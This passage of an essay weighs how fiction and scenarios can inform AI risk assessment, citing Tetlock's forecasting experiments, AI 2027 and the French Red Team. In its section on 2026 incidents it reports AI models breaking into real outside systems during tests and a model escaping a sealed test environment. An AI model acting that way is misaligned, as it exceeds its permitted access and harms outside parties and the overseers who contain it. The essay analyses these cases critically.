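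This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody presents the imagined storm as something that happened. It also limits good-story bias, since the laws of physics restrict what the scientists can write. There are no equally reliable laws for how a superhuman AI would behave, so a storyline about AI depends much more on its author's judgement.

From 2020 to 2023, the French armed forces employed a group of novelists, screenwriters and illustrators, called the Red Team, to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and officers worked with them. In one published scenario, a pirate nation attacks a space elevator in French Guiana. In another, communities live inside their own digital versions of reality and no longer agree on basic facts.

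France is very unlikely to have a space elevator to defend by then. The exercise can still be useful if it shows officers that they have assumed every serious enemy is a state, or assumed citizens will believe the government in an emergency. A planner who has always worked with those assumptions may not notice them. But outsiders can't tell whether the novelists improved any plans, because the defence ministry kept part of the work secret.

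*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* uses the history of environmental ethics to make a similar case for speculation about computing. Speculation can suggest new ways to frame an issue, bring out values that people would otherwise neglect, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than either the storylines or the Red Team's work. It describes events month by month, with an invented American company and a Chinese rival. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses control, and another in which the leading company slows down. Separate companion documents are meant to support its assumptions about computing power, the speed of AI research and the goals that AI systems might acquire.

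This format makes consequences easier to follow. A reader who accepts that AI will soon do most AI research can see what that might mean for security, employment and relations with China, and how a problem in one area could worsen problems in others. It also makes disagreement more precise, because a sceptic has to identify the month in which the story goes wrong. Readers can also compare the story's dates with real events, which is impossible with most films.

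The same details invite the conjunction fallacy. A scenario with this many dated events is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but one missed date would be weak evidence about the general danger. The title could also easily mislead anyone who knew nothing else about the scenario. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for the key developments, but several of them thought these were more likely than not to come later.

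### Imagining too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, found that experts forecast worse after working through more scenarios, which suggests that scenarios do more than widen people's thinking. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock tried the technique on political experts, asking them to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the experiment in *Mind Wide Open*.

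Before the exercise, the probabilities the experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Each outcome seemed more likely once the experts had pictured how it might happen. They also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

The experts who did worst were "foxes" (Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas) judging their own specialty. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. A willingness to consider strange futures may therefore be a weakness when someone produces many of them.

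This is better evidence against scenarios than anything from the film studies, because Tetlock tested experts and could compare their answers with what happened. But it is only evidence against using scenarios to set probabilities. An assessor might still use them to find possibilities that everyone had missed.

Training may reduce the problem. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Less than an hour of training in probability judgement improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Other forecasters in the tournament learned to develop scenarios instead. *Better forecasting* explains that their training covered best and worst cases and the rule that the chances of all the options must add up to 100%.

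If an expert's probability estimates add up to 158%, dividing each by 1.58 brings the total to 100% and turns a 30% chance into 19%. This doesn't correct for one scenario being much more vivid than the rest. It also requires estimates for every outcome, but surveys about AI often ask only for the chance of catastrophe, so any inflation goes unnoticed. Asking the same people for the chances of good and middling futures would be an easy way to check for it.

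### When there is something to observe

Assessors need fiction less once they have real events to study, and AI systems produced some in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

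Investigators can study a failure that occurs in a test in ways they can't study one in a film. They can read the records, look for the cause, and repeat the test with one condition changed to see how often the same thing happens. They can also find out whether a safeguard works. After enough tests, they have the start of a record of past cases, at least for the milder failures.

The four cases look little like *The Terminator*, since the models were carrying out tasks people had given them. They are closer to the misread orders and bad judgements of risk that were so common among the fictional failures counted in *SciFi-Benchmark*. Some writers had therefore imagined roughly the right kind of mistake, but before 2026 nobody could have told from the stories which writers had done so.

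People can still disagree about how to interpret real incidents. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, discusses a similar case at OpenAI, in which a model that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test reached the data platform Hugging Face. News reports said it had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation. She points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She thinks the AI was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

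Ball and Mitchell are right that people made serious mistakes, and talk of rogue machines can hide them. Poor security explains how a model could escape, but an assessor also wants to know what the model does when it has the chance. Anthropic's account of its own incidents includes both a human error and reckless behaviour by the models. Both are real problems and need separate remedies.

Ball has a stronger point about what people infer from these events. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, how AI could lead to extinction, he cited the OpenAI incident. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether Coxon had anything more. The incident is far from extinction, and connecting the two requires a scenario.

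The seven-step plot gives a rough idea of how much an incident should change an estimate. If one step has now happened, its chance rises from 70% to 100%, and the chance of the whole plot rises from about 8% to about 12%. Nobody has observed the other six steps. The incident might also raise or lower the estimates for those steps, depending on how quickly people noticed it and what they did next.

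An incident can also become a story when people retell it, as Harari did with the GPT-4 experiment, so assessors need the original records.

### Stories that change the machines

Fiction may also change the risk itself, because AI language models learn from huge collections of text that include stories about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on stories about AIs that behave well improved the models' own conduct. The researchers added these stories deliberately, so their result doesn't show that *The Terminator* has made any model hostile. But a story that is worthless as evidence of what AI will do could still affect the behavior of a model trained on it, so people who assess AI have a reason to ask which stories a model has learned from.

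### A division of labour

Both sides could accept a rule that assessors may use stories to identify possible dangers but not to estimate how probable they are. Novelists, film-makers and scenario writers would help to list dangers, work out their consequences and expose hidden assumptions. Assessors would then estimate the probabilities from tests, incidents, trends and the arguments of people who know the technology, and would say when they had too little evidence to give a number.

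Tversky and Kahneman's advice about scenarios comes close to this rule, and Bostrom already followed something like it. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, he gave an eleven-step argument about how evolution might gradually destroy everything people value. He told readers it was not a rigorous proof and called it "something like a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Nordmann would probably accept only part of the rule. He would let stories help people decide what kind of future they want, but would start any search for dangers with current research.

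In his essay, Yudkowsky rejects the rule at its first stage because he thinks borrowed stories do harm while people are still deciding what to consider, when "remembered fictions rush in and do your thinking for you". But he doesn't object to all invented events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Soares, spends several chapters on the story of a fictional AI called Sable. They wrote the story to illustrate an argument they had already made, rather than starting with someone else's film. He might accept a version of the rule that allowed only purpose-built scenarios, but that version would exclude most of the fiction the public knows.

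Ball objects mainly to the second stage. The Anthropic engineer Evan Hubinger estimated at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Ball complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at this figure, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He would rather see urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Keeping fiction out of risk assessment wouldn't answer Ball's objection, because Hubinger could have given the same figure even if nobody had ever made a film about AI.
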